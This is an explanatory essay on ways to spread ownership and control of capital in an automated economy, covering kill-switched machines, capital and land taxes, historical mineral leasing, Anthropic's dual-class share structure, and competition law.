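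People can also sell what they receive. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash. American veterans did the same with their land warrants. Trammell and Ho mention restricting sales, which would keep ownership spread out but stop a family from using its capital in an emergency.

Voting at shareholder meetings also gives little control to someone with one share among billions. Many small investors own index funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. A democratic state fund could therefore give citizens more influence over a company than millions of separate accounts would, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge.

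### Machines with an off switch

The most forceful option they consider is to give each citizen some valuable equipment with a device that can redirect, shut down or even destroy it. They admit that this might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if a government did it badly. They want to show what control over capital would look like in its most extreme form.

The earlier wage example illustrates how much such switches could be worth. Joint output was 100, the machines could make 90 alone, and the worker got 10. If the worker could switch off half the machines, the owner could make only 45 alone, and an equal split of the surplus would give the worker 32.5.

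A single citizen's switch would matter little in a large economy, so people would have to act together, as strikers do. Hackers might take over the switches, and criminals might threaten their owners. Companies would also have reason to build new machines without switches. If the total number of machines doubled every year and none of the new ones had switches, citizens who began with control of half the machines would control about 3% of them after four years. The law would have to cover new machines from the start, and someone would have to inspect them.

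### The problem of taxing capital

A government has to get the money or shares from somebody before it can give them out. Trammell and Patel expect this to become harder, because owners of machines could move their investments abroad more easily than they can today.

Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax on capital. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor reinvests everything, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months.

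Many factories now stay in places with high taxes because they need workers with the right skills. A robot factory could go to an almost empty country, or eventually to international waters or space. Today's tax havens have small economies, so larger countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. Under full automation, the country that attracted the most machines might outgrow all the others, which would then be afraid to punish it.

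The Sanders bill would still tax a company that moved offshore if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. This rule would stop moves that exist mainly on paper, but not moves in which the managers left and new investors took over. AI might help governments catch tax cheats and hold each other to agreements, though Trammell and Patel call this a tenuous hope.

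A tax on capital would also slow growth more than it does now. Growth in rich countries today comes mainly from better labor-saving technology, so if people save less, the economy ends up smaller but does not grow more slowly forever. If machines could do all the work, growth would depend on how much of their income owners reinvested. Let *r* be the return on capital, *t* the tax rate on that return, and *s* the fraction of after-tax income that owners reinvest. If the people who receive the tax money spend all of it, the growth rate is

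$$g = s\,(1-t)\,r$$

Suppose the return is 20% and owners reinvest three-quarters of what they keep. The last two columns compare the amounts after 30 years with total income at the start.

| Tax rate | Growth per year | Total income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 66 | 0 |
| 20% | 12% | 30 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 9% | 13 | 5.3 |

The 40% tax raises more revenue than the 20% tax for the first 25 years, but less after that. Under either tax, the government could eventually give people several times today's total income. Slower growth is therefore a reason to choose the rate carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving capital untaxed.

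The Sanders bill would discourage investment in a different way. It would take half of any new shares a company issued, including those used to pay employees, which would make raising money for new machines much more expensive. The bill's single levy on existing shares would not discourage investment if people believed it would not be repeated, because it would fall on investments they had already made.

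In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel observe that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a simple economy of this kind. It would support people's incomes, but the biggest savers would still end up with nearly all the capital.

### Taxes on land, inheritance and saving

Taxes on land and natural resources avoid both problems. Landlords cannot take their land abroad, and a tax does not reduce the number of acres. But nobody will want to own an acre that earns $100 a year if the tax on it is $120, so the tax cannot raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5% of world income. Officials would also have to work out how much of a farm's value comes from the land and how much from improvements such as irrigation.

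A resource tax that raised at most 5% of output would be too little to stop fortunes from growing apart, but it could still support people. US output is roughly $90,000 a person, so 5% is about $4,500. If the economy became 50 times as large and the share stayed the same, the tax could raise up to $225,000 a person. Trammell and Patel's objection applies much less to people who only want to prevent poverty than to those who want to limit inequality.

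They think a tax on large inheritances would be less of a deterrent to saving than other taxes on capital. People generally care less about their heirs' spending than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. The government could use the revenue to add to small inheritances or give every baby some capital. But if AI-driven medicine greatly extended lives, the government would collect the tax less often.

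Another option is to make rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. American foundations already have to pay out 5%. In a fully automated economy the minimum would need to be much higher, because capital would probably earn far more than 5%. One drawback is that billionaires might meet the minimum by spending more on lobbying, unless the law excluded that.

Small investors would also fall behind more slowly if they could buy into the private companies with the highest returns. Governments could change taxes and regulations so that more companies went public, or let banks invest more of their depositors' money in these private companies, though taxpayers might then have to cover the banks' losses through deposit insurance. Neither change would help the quarter of Americans who have no wealth to invest.

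### Leasing resources instead of giving them away

Governments could avoid part of the tax problem by not giving resources away. When Congress let miners take gold from public land for free, it gave up the chance to charge them rent. An owner that leases out land can collect a share of whatever the land produces without guessing the value in advance.

From 1824 to 1846 the US government leased lead mines in the Galena district of Illinois, Iowa and Wisconsin, as Clay and Wright explain in Cole and Ostrom's book. Miners received exclusive permits to work particular areas and had to take their ore to licensed smelters. The smelters owed the government a 10% royalty, so officials could watch a few smelters instead of every miner.

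The system worked fairly well in the 1820s. In the 1830s many people stopped paying or ignored the rules, and the federal government could not control even its own agents. The agents helped smelters avoid the royalty and fraudulently sold valuable mineral land at the minimum price for farmland, almost certainly in return for bribes. Lead mining expanded from 1836 to 1840 but brought the government no revenue. Officials then tried to lease copper land in Michigan but gave up in 1846. Gold was discovered in California two years later, even farther from Washington.

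Automated monitoring would solve some of these problems, though this is an inference, as Clay and Wright do not discuss it. Sensors could weigh each load of ore, and satellites could show where machines were digging. A smelter would find it harder to hide its output, and an agent could not easily pass off a lead mine as a farm. The government would need its own sensors, because a company that controlled the mine's software could falsify the records.

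Better measurement would not help if officials did not want to collect. The United States still charges no royalty on gold from public land. A 10% royalty on gold from the land that Barrick bought for under $10,000 would have raised over $1.1 billion if the company had mined all the gold. Alaska shows that a government can earn money from leases, but it had the advantage of dealing with a few large oil companies that sent their oil through one pipeline.

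Leasing also has economic drawbacks. A royalty on output makes some poor ore unprofitable to mine, and a company whose lease is about to end has little reason to look after the site. In space, a landlord would be hard to find because the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from owning the ground they would lease out.

### Owning shares without controlling the company

Shares give people control only if they carry enough votes. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public in November 2026 with five classes of stock, of which the public could buy only Class A. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, so all the Class A shares together cannot carry more than 49.9% on those matters. A company owned by Anthropic's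 seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which earns no dividends.

Another single share limits the founders' control by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, choose most of the board. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their share's votes split the same way as those of Class A holders. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

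Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders would then together own about 2% of Anthropic but keep 50.1% of the vote. Giving the other 98% to the public would spread most of the profits but leave the founders with their voting majority. A fund that took half of the Class A shares would have at most about 25% of the vote. The Sanders bill would give the government the votes attached to the shares it received, but it is hard to see how a company could hand over half of one share.

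*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but leaves important safety decisions to a small group. Anthropic has also put shares worth about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund. These Class N shares generally carry no votes, so this arrangement also separates the benefits of ownership from control.

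### What company and competition law could change

Legislators could require companies to give every share one vote, or make extra votes expire after a set number of years. The New York Stock Exchange generally refused to list companies with unequal votes from the 1920s to the 1980s. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose a similar rule on its own, so Congress would probably have to pass one.

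Unequal shareholder votes have become much more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors have not obviously suffered. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes. The figures also do not measure how such companies treat people who do not own them.

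A rule giving every share equal votes would mostly transfer power from founders to other rich people, because rich households own nearly all the stock. It would do more good after a government had spread ownership widely.

A government can also gain control over a company without buying much of it. The United States took a "golden share", which carries special governance rights, in US Steel as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. A similar share in an AI company could let the public block certain decisions without a 50% levy, though in practice the administration in office would hold that power.

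Competition law deals with companies that have too much power over a market. American authorities can block mergers and sue a company that shuts out its rivals, but the law generally lets a company keep a monopoly it won by making a better product. Breaking up a company does not redistribute its ownership. When the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, shareholders received stock in all of them, and John D. Rockefeller became richer as the share prices rose.

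Breaking up large companies could still give customers and governments more bargaining power, because they could threaten to switch suppliers and no single owner could stop all of a country's machines. The case against breakups is that AI developers spread large fixed costs over many customers, so smaller companies might charge more or fall behind foreign competitors. The Sanders bill would require large companies to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days, but it would not split one AI business into several.

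Public ownership might weaken competition. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that a government role in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and harm consumers. The argument has some force if the government owns half of every large AI company, because a price war between them would reduce the government's income. Officials who enforced competition law would then reduce the dividend that other officials had promised to voters.
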